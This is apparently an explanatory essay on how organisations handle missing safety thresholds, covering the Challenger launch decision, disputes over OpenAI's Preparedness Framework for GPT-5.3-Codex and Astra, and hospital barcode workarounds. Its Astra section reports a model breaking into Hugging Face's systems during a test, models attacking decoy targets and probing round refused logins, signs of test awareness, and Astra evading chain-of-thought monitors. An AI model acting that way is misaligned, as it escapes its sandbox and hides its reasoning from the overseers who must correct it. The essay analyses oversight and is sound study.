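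Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, and that this time it was trying to prove that the motor would not work.

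At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director, Gene Thomas, learned of the objections before the launch. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had been given that information.

Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, because nobody had ever launched with so much ice. Nobody had set a limit for ice either, and NASA's managers did not treat Rockwell's statement as an objection. The ice turned out not to have caused the accident.

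### What did the evidence show?

The people on the call had some physical evidence. In 1985 Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that a secondary ring that had not sealed within about a third of a second had only a slight chance of sealing. Against this, Mulloy could cite two tests at 30°F in which a ring did seal, though not in a real joint. Another test had shown that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it.

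They also had the flight history, but the Commission found that managers compared only the flights with damaged rings. Simonoff (1999) lists the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Seven had damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Two rings were damaged on the coldest of these flights and two on the warmest, so a trend is hard to see among the seven. It is easier to see when the other 16 flights are included.

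| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because whoever does this calculation has already seen where to draw the line. (The Commission's own count has 20 warm flights instead of 19, because it includes one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

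Averaging over every flight hides the pattern as much as leaving out the undamaged flights does. According to an inquiry exhibit published by NASA, 6 primary rings eroded in 171 field joints, or 3.5 percent, and the primary ring sealed in every field joint examined. These figures are reassuring only if the next flight will be like the average one.

Another possible cause was the leak test. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure it used to check the field joints for leaks, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did 11 warmer flights, and only two of those had damage in the field joints.

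In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a reanalysis of the 23 flights. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the probability that a joint suffers damage and *t* is its temperature, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

and the analyst picks the *a* and *b* that make the observed damage most likely. One version uses the number of damaged joints out of the six on each flight. A simpler version uses only whether a flight had any damage. Both showed strong evidence that temperature mattered. Fitting the first version to Simonoff's table gives *a* ≈ 5.08 and *b* ≈ −0.116. Each joint then has about a 14 percent chance of damage at 60°F and an 82 percent chance at 31°F (−1°C), the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. At 31°F that means damage to about five of the six joints.

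A damaged primary ring causes a catastrophic failure only if gas also gets past the secondary ring. Allowing for this, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13 percent or more. Waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced the probability to about 2 percent, also a minimum estimate.

*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, by the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, makes a similar calculation. At 31°F it gives each joint a 95 percent chance of erosion in the primary ring. On earlier flights, gas blew past an eroded primary ring about 29 percent of the time, and it eroded the secondary ring in two of the seven cases where it got past. Multiplying these together gives about an 8 percent chance per joint that hot gas erodes the secondary ring, which is the last seal. No secondary ring had ever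 failed, so there was no data on how likely an eroded one was to fail. Boisjoly had called it a "jump ball" in a memo six months before the accident. If that means even odds, and the six joints fail independently, the chance of losing the shuttle is about 21 percent. The committee also found that leak-check pressure had no significant effect on erosion in the field joints.

These figures are imprecise because Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than those on any earlier flight. The committee's 90 percent confidence interval for the first estimate, 95 percent, runs from 50 to 100 percent. But the decision didn't require much precision. Waiting for a warmer day would have reduced the risk several-fold, and even at 60°F the estimated chance of killing the crew was 2 percent.

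The Commission found that before the launch, neither NASA nor Thiokol had carefully studied the flight history for a link between cold and damage, although they had had a year to do so since the 53°F flight. NASA's culture did not encourage that kind of work. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything".

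### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argues that the engineers had the right theory but presented it so badly that they failed to persuade anyone. None of the 13 charts Thiokol sent plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* summarises the complaint that Thiokol had arranged the data by launch date. Tufte drew the missing graph and claimed that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

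Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph. The engineers did not know the temperatures for all the earlier launches, and had asked for data that they never received. Robison and colleagues also fault the graph for mixing O-ring temperatures with air temperatures and for measuring the wrong kind of damage. The engineers were most worried about gas blowing past the primary ring, whereas Tufte's damage scale also counts erosion. Boisjoly is defending his own conduct, but the Commission's table of flights supports the point about damage. Gas had blown past field-joint rings on only two flights, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. A graph of that damage alone would have had two points, and NASA's managers were already using the 75°F flight to argue against the engineers.

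The criticism applies more to the two organisations than to the engineers. Somebody with access to all the temperatures could have drawn Tufte's graph at any time in 1985, and it would have been useful. It is much less clear that the graph would have changed the decision that night. Lund accepted the engineers' conclusion without a graph, and gave it up when he thought he had to prove that the motor would fail, which no graph of flights at 53°F and above could have proved for a launch at 31°F.

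### GPT-5.3-Codex

Forty years later, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about a release that depended on another quantity with no written limit. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. Misalignment here means the model itself doing harm, for instance by deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Because SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, the group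 was in effect accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

OpenAI denied this, saying the extra safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity capability was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

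The disputed words are in two tables. In the first, OpenAI lists what it must do about a model with High cybersecurity capability, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". That requirement does not mention autonomy, but in the adjacent column, which describes the risks, OpenAI warns that a model with this level of skill, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", could get around its monitoring and undermine its control of every other risk.

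The Midas Project reads the list of safeguards literally and takes the column about risks only as an explanation of why the list exists. OpenAI reads each safeguard as a response to a particular risk, so the safeguard isn't needed when that risk is absent. Both readings are possible, but the first is closer to the text. OpenAI wrote conditions into the list when it wanted them, as the words about large-scale internal deployment show.

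Those words also complicate the accusation, because they tie the duty to wide use inside the company, so a public release would not by itself breach it. OpenAI's staff very likely did use its newest coding model widely, but the dispute, as Nolan reports it, was about autonomy.

The second table covers capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy. The row on long-range autonomy says that if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", OpenAI will "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report". Read literally, this supports the Midas Project and goes further, since even a model that was High only in biology would need a report. But because the requirement is in that row, it may apply only to models with long-range autonomy. A neighbouring row, on models that undermine their safeguards, begins with the same condition and then refers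 to "the discovered capability", which suggests that somebody has already found that capability. This table therefore gives OpenAI better support than the first.

A third passage seems more decisive. It lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If a model without autonomy were exempt from the requirement, there would be little reason to list this as a way of meeting it. The most natural reading of the whole framework is that OpenAI was required to produce a safeguards report on misalignment, and could have argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to do serious harm. This reading is stricter than OpenAI's but would not necessarily have delayed the release.

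Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy, and the framework sets no threshold for that. It describes the capability as carrying out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack. It gives no test or score, and lists autonomy among the capabilities that may need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to assess autonomy and had relied on substitute tests, confirmed by the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, but it had no written threshold to cite either.

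When Nolan's article appeared on 10 February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

### When the objector has to write the rule

NASA had no numerical limit for the seals, so its managers used the flight record as their limit. Shuttles had flown 24 times under the existing criteria and returned, so those criteria seemed good enough. The engineers also relied on past flights, though more cautiously, by taking the coldest one as their limit. But past flights could only show what had happened in warmer conditions, and the dispute was about a colder day. At OpenAI, the accepted practice was the company's ordinary review, and its spokesperson said in the company's defence that the model had completed it. That review had never before been used on a model rated High in cybersecurity.

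In both cases the people who objected also had to supply the missing rule. Thiokol's engineers had an afternoon to produce a temperature limit, and NASA's managers then criticised them for having only just produced it. The Midas Project had to use public benchmarks to argue how much autonomy was too much, because OpenAI had not defined this. The comparison has limits, because Thiokol could have stopped the launch by sticking to its advice, whereas the Midas Project was an outside group complaining after the release. Nobody has shown that the missing safeguards in the OpenAI case led to harm.

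An organisation cannot reasonably be expected to have a number for everything, but it can decide in advance what to do when it lacks one. In 1986 nobody knew the temperature at which the seals would fail, but McDonald thought NASA already had a rule for such cases, under which no part of the shuttle could fly outside the conditions NASA had qualified it for. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for models that may be hiding their abilities during tests. If the testers cannot overcome the problem, they are to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The framework has no equivalent for autonomy. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as autonomous until a good enough test showed otherwise.

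## What happens when the threshold is written but the required safeguards are not?

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had listed the safeguards but had no threshold for autonomy. Six months later, its new Astra model appeared to have reached a level of cybersecurity capability that OpenAI had described in 2025, but the company had not written down which safeguards a model at that level needed. Those safeguards were a reserved procedure, like the empty entry for hydrogen pumps in the pump company's rulebook.

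### Stop, carry on, or ask someone

If an order for a hydrogen pump arrives before anyone has written the required procedure, the company needs a default. The rulebook could forbid building the pump until the procedure is written, let the factory carry on under its ordinary rules, or name people, such as the chief engineer, to decide each order. Without a default, the factory will probably carry on unless someone thinks to ask the chief engineer.

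In nuclear power and aviation, operations mostly stop when the required safeguards are not written. The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors require operators to begin the shutdown process within an hour if equipment is outside its limits and no other instruction applies. An airline cannot fly passengers with broken safety equipment that is not on its minimum equipment list. In both industries the regulator can grant relief, so the stop need not last long. NASA, by contrast, launched Challenger in 1986 even though no launch criterion covered the temperature of its booster joints.

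A stop rule holds up the organisation until it writes the missing procedure, which gives it a good reason to write the procedure early. Once the order has arrived, the rule also gives it a reason to write a thin procedure in a hurry, or to decide that the pump isn't really a hydrogen pump. If the factory can carry on without the procedure, the gap causes it no delay and the procedure may never get written. That is tolerable when any harm would be small and easy to undo. Leaving the decision to named people makes most sense when nobody can foresee the cases well enough to write rules for them, but the result then depends on who those people are and what else they want at the time.

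A developer that stops also loses more when its competitors don't. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. This is a serious argument if the developer that pauses is more careful than the others, but any developer can believe that about itself.

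OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains all three defaults. For models at the Critical level, the default is to stop. For long-range autonomy, it is mostly to carry on. OpenAI asks for a safeguards report but will decide what autonomy should mean for release later, "as this category matures". OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision, so it has discretion even over the stop rule.

### The Critical clause

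A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop ways to exploit them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

This threshold comes with an instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Critical thresholds for biology and AI research come with the same instruction. The framework has several pages of example safeguards and a list of required security practices for the High level, but no equivalent for Critical. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it set no date for the update.

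The clause lets OpenAI decide when its own halt ends, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard. No outsider has to approve the standard, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish it.

The framework separately requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release. This requirement is easy to confuse with the halt clause. In the pump factory, the halt clause would depend on whether anyone has written the hydrogen procedure, while the safeguards requirement would depend on whether this particular pump is safe enough. An engineer could honestly judge the pump safe enough before anyone had written the procedure.

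### From 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI was already slowing down before it suspected that Astra was Critical. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then went through this work item by item to decide what could safely resume. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets.)

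On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This is a cautious standard because it requires extra safeguards even without proof that the model is Critical. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced stricter isolation, encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements, while allowing other work to continue.

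OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

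OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for it. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. On 1 September, the company announced that it now believed Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had put at that level. In the same post, it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for the model to be released.

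OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. At first it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme for vetted defenders.

Not every other developer saw a need to pause. Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Sam Altman defended OpenAI's slowdown by saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

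### Was Astra really at the Critical level?

OpenAI had good evidence that it was. Its experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but did not suggest any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also succeeded against an operating system within 12 hours.

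The outside evidence was slightly weaker. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have argued that Astra fell just short of it. OpenAI deserves credit for not making that argument.

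### What evidence did OpenAI give for the safeguards?

OpenAI wanted to guard against someone using Astra for a serious cyberattack and against Astra doing something harmful that nobody had asked for.

For the first danger, the headline result was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. According to the system card, other AI models wrote these prompts, and OpenAI tested Astra without the extra filters that protect the public version. Half the prompts came from a model that had not helped produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

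The improvement is much too large to be chance, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 88.4 to 94.4 for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1 for Sol. But the comparison favors Astra, because the attackers were told to get past earlier GPT models. Astra's 91.5 percent was also its lowest score in the test's five categories, which also covered biology and violence. Cybersecurity was the only area in which OpenAI had rated the model Critical.

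About one jailbreak in twelve still worked on the model alone, so safety depended heavily on the other layers, which OpenAI also tested. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help developing attacks, and it added protections against them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks, with more information than an ordinary user would have, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is reassuring about attackers with similar skill and time, but OpenAI considers it likely that some widely reusable jailbreaks exist for any model of this type.

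For the second danger, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It took some of the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation and placed decoy targets in the surrounding test system. A well-behaved model should leave the decoys alone, however badly the real task is going. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In an updated version of the test that OpenAI ran later in September, the rates were 59.6 percent for Sol and still zero for Astra.

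Both models ran without production safeguards, so the 56 percent does not describe how Sol behaves for ordinary users. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys like these, though its training did penalise cheating in other tasks. The test used only two kinds of decoy, and on 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of failures in such tests does not make a model reliable everywhere. Astra did fail a milder test involving barriers such as a refused login during office work. At its highest reasoning setting, it looked for a way round them in 19 percent of attempts, compared with 64 percent for Sol.

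Astra may also have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' coding work, its written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 8.83 percent of tasks, compared with 2.56 percent for Sol.

One safeguard, monitoring, became weaker with Astra. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. In one experiment, Astra revealed less in its reasoning when testers merely mentioned that a monitor was reading it, though a monitor that could also see its actions caught every case.

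OpenAI responds that most of these results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to misbehave in the first place. But monitoring exists to catch misbehaviour when training fails, so better training doesn't easily justify weaker monitoring. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, argues that several of the system card's claims about Astra's alignment are unjustified. It also suggests that some of the "better aligned" behaviour could be a warning sign.

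OpenAI also promises in the system card not to accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It planned to share more about this approach in the coming months. Astra's release therefore filled one gap in OpenAI's rules, at least for one model, but created a new one concerning this limit.

### Was pausing some of the work a "halt"?

OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra, although its preparedness framework required it to halt further development. On 7 August, OpenAI presented its new controls as steps "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework", but the framework required more than slowing down.

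OpenAI could reply that the clause did not yet apply, because it covers models that have reached the Critical level, and until 1 September the company only suspected that Astra had. This is a fair reading of the clause, but a bad way to run a stop rule, because a developer could avoid any halt by testing slowly. It also fits poorly with the rest of the framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical.

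A better defence is that a complete halt would have been self-defeating, because somebody had to keep running Astra to learn what it could do and which safeguards worked on it. OpenAI gave priority to that kind of work, and a well-drafted clause would have exempted it. But the defence doesn't cover everything that continued, and certainly not the large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra.

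OpenAI could also argue that its new requirements were the missing standard. The halt would then have applied to each piece of work only until it met them. This defence fits the events of August better than the other two, but it succeeds only if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard.

### Was a Critical standard ever written?

A standard has to work for the next model as well. Any engineer can apply the written hydrogen procedure to any hydrogen pump, whereas the chief engineer's judgment that one pump is fine applies only to that pump.

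OpenAI came fairly close to writing down the required safeguards for work inside the company. By September, its rules for Astra-based models included encrypted weights, monitoring whenever a model used tools, alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it, and a period of restricted use after that. An inspector with access to the company could check most of these.

Some of the rules were quite exact. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

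The rules for release were much vaguer. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards for models with Astra's level of cybersecurity capability must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model for the most serious attacks, and must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These goals could apply to a later model, but OpenAI published no figure for how robust or how rapid the safeguards must be. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the jailbreaks, and an outsider cannot tell whether 85 percent would have been enough or 95 percent too low.

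The timing is also a problem because OpenAI published these goals in the same post that announced Astra had met them. The people who chose the wording already knew the test results, a situation that written criteria are supposed to prevent.

OpenAI may have a fuller standard that the public cannot see. Under the framework, staff are to set a required level for each safeguard, and the published system card only summarises their internal report, which includes details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for the public, such as information that could help attackers. According to OpenAI, that report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that "these safeguards are sufficient for Astra's public launch", which is a judgement about one model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework in 2025 for setting no level of assurance for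 safeguards, and sixteen months later that criticism still applied, at a more dangerous level of capability.

The public evidence suggests that OpenAI wrote a usable standard for developing Critical models but relied on judgement to decide whether to release them. The framework's default was to stop, but in practice named people made the decision.

OpenAI may have decided well. It disclosed its suspicion within a day, held back its largest training run for weeks, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the clause, because the Hugging Face incident gave the company a separate reason to slow down. Someone who prefers case-by-case judgement could reasonably say the outcome was better than either a rigid halt or carrying on as normal.

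Even so, OpenAI could have been open about departing from the clause. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments and the leadership decides on them. The company could have used this process in early August to exempt safety testing from the halt, or published a signed waiver like NASA's, with a reason and an expiry date. Its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September did not mention the halt clause, so a reader would have had to find it in a table in the framework to know it existed.

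It is also unclear whether anyone could have enforced the clause. The California law at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute requires a developer to follow its published framework, but in May 2026 OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose, not the Preparedness Framework. The two documents only partly overlap, so breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework would not necessarily break the law.

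### The remaining gaps

The rewrite that OpenAI promised in August may settle some of this. The GPT-6.2 system card still used the old levels in November, which suggests that the rewrite either had not taken effect or had kept them. The same month, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which could partly substitute for a Critical standard.

Version 2 has the same instruction to halt for biology and AI research, and it lacks the same standard. OpenAI has started earlier in biology. Although Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four of the company's current tests for Critical biological capability, OpenAI has already held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, begun work on four detailed scenarios, and listed safeguards it might use. If it turns that list into a standard before a model reaches the threshold, nobody will have to argue about what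 "halt" means.

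## Why do unofficial workarounds arise, and are they always harmful?

Unlike OpenAI's leaders, who could decide how to handle a gap in their own rules, a nurse on a night shift can't rewrite the hospital's medication policy. When the policy gets in the way, the nurse can obey it anyway, look for someone who can change it, or work around it.

Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on each drug and another on the patient's wristband before giving the drug. An alert appears if the drug does not match the patient's orders. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this process at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and reviewed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They found copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, clipboards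 and scanners, and some nurses wore several patients' barcodes on one sleeve. When a nurse scans a copy, the computer records that the right patient got the drug, even if the nurse gave it to someone else.

Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, few of which look like laziness. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, scanner batteries died, and some drugs would not scan because their barcodes were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and took in only the scanner, which meant they could not see the carts' warnings.

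In the month the logs cover, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of about 308,000 drug administrations and for 4.2 percent of patient identifications. These figures do not measure how common workarounds were. An override is more like a waiver, because the system officially allows it and prompts the nurse for a reason. A nurse who scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorjamb doesn't need an override, so the logs record that workaround as compliance.

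The equipment has improved since then, but *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, still found unusable barcodes and a poor fit between the technology and nurses' work.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, distinguishes work as imagined by the people who write the rules from work as done by the people who follow them. Whoever wrote the scanning procedure probably assumed a charged battery, a dry wristband and a patient who was awake. Hollnagel argues that people constantly have to adjust to conditions the rule-writers did not foresee, and that these adjustments explain both why work usually goes well and why it sometimes goes badly.

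Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives another reason for the mismatch. Instructions tend to cover one task in isolation, while workers have several under way at once. Rasmussen concludes that in practice nobody follows rules to the letter, and points out that civil servants can strike by working according to the rules. If obeying every rule would stop an office's work, the office normally depends on people bending some of them.

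Osborne's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, compares practice as desired, as required and as observed. In the hospital, the desired practice is to give the right drug to the right patient, the required practice is to scan the wristband, and the observed practice may be to scan the doorjamb. The gap between observed and required practice needs a different repair from the gap between required and desired practice. Better scanners might bring nurses back to the required practice. But if that practice would not protect patients even when everyone followed it, somebody has to rewrite it, because stricter enforcement would not fix it.

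Osborne argues that decades of attempts to improve software safety practice seem to have been largely ineffective, perhaps because they did not address the real causes. The evidence for this is partly anecdotal, but the suggestion to find out which gap exists before trying to close it is sensible whether or not the argument is correct.

### How practice drifts

A mismatch between a rule and the work can explain a single workaround, but it doesn't explain why practice would keep moving in the same direction for years. Rasmussen explains this by picturing work in a space bounded by business failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers cut costs to keep the company away from business failure, and workers save effort to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures tend to push work towards the accident boundary.

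Unofficial workarounds can arise without anyone intending them. People vary how they do a job from day to day and keep the variations that save time. A safety campaign counteracts this only while someone keeps it going, whereas the pressure to save money and effort is constant.

People also get little warning, because dangerous work usually has several layers of protection and breaching one of them has no visible effect. Suppose a nurse picks up the wrong drug once in 1,000 doses, and two independent checks each catch nine out of ten mistakes. The wrong drug then reaches a patient once in 100,000 doses. If the nurse skips one check, that rises to once in 10,000. A nurse who gives 10,000 doses a year would go from one such error a decade to one a year, but could easily work for months without seeing anything go wrong, and would save time on every shift.

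In Diane Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance, people who examine an anomaly and accept it come to consider it normal, and they judge the next anomaly against this changed standard. Vaughan stresses that the people who kept launching shuttles despite damaged seals mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk. The phrase now often refers to people getting used to breaking rules, but the process she described can happen without any rule-breaking.

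The acid pump from the start of this reference shows how far accepted readings can drift above a written limit. Its written limit is a leak of 2 millilitres an hour. Suppose the engineers accept a reading up to 5 percent above the highest one they have already shipped without a complaint. If each new case uses the whole allowance, the highest accepted reading after *n* steps is 2 × 1.05ⁿ millilitres an hour.

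| Steps | Highest accepted leak (ml an hour) | Excess over the written limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.10 | 5% |
| 5 | 2.55 | 28% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 63% |
| 15 | 4.16 | 108% |
| 20 | 5.31 | 165% |

By the fifteenth step, the factory is shipping pumps that leak twice as much as the limit allows, although no pump was more than 5 percent worse than an earlier one that had been fine. The 5 percent tolerance led to this only because the engineers measured it from the last exception. If they had always measured it from the written limit, they would never have gone above 2.1.

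The absence of injuries is also limited evidence that the pumps were safe. Even if each of those 15 pumps had a 1 in 20 chance of injuring somebody, nobody would be injured about 46 percent of the time.

The original limit might have been too strict, and a pump that leaks 4 millilitres might be safe. In that case, the engineers have slowly corrected a bad rule. Until a pump failed, the shipping record would look the same whether or not the leak was safe, so somebody has to test pumps that leak 4 millilitres. If the test goes well, the company can change the written limit.

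### When separate workarounds meet

A workaround can be safe for the person using it but dangerous in combination with someone else's. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions made in different places and at different times. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers all made the ship less stable. The company had moved the ship to a port whose berth did not suit it, so the crew had to dock differently, and managers were pressing them to leave quickly. Each decision saved somebody time or money, and no one making them could see all the others.

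Rasmussen therefore doubts that preventing the final mistake would have helped much, because in a system this close to the boundary, another ordinary slip would probably have caused an accident later. This is hard to prove for any particular ferry, since we can't observe what would have happened if the doors had been shut. But disciplining only the person who left the doors open doesn't fix the overloading.

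Unofficial workarounds can arise without commercial pressure. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes how practice had moved away from the written procedures over about three years of mostly uneventful flying. Helicopter crews routinely entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it for enemy aircraft. They also stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone, which was convenient for short trips over the border. The fighter pilots used a different frequency and expected to be the first aircraft in the zone.

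Snook calls this practical drift. Local habits worked well enough while the helicopters and fighters kept out of each other's way, and because nothing had gone wrong, each group was unaware of the others' habits. On the day the aircraft met, each group relied on the other to follow the rulebook, but the helicopter crews and the controllers who were supposed to coordinate everyone no longer followed it.

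Rasmussen and Snook suggest somewhat different remedies. Relieving cost pressure should help if that pressure causes the drift, as Rasmussen argues. But a generous budget would not prevent the drift Snook describes, if it arises simply because the written procedure is awkward and people's own version works. In that case, the groups would need to practise together often enough to discover each other's habits.

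These accounts were all written in hindsight. Investigators who know an accident happened can arrange earlier decisions into a path that leads to it, and they rarely study similar organisations that drifted just as far without an accident. Rasmussen himself warns that after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice. If people also break that rule on most other days, a breach on the day of the accident is weak evidence of what caused it.

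### Do workarounds harm patients?

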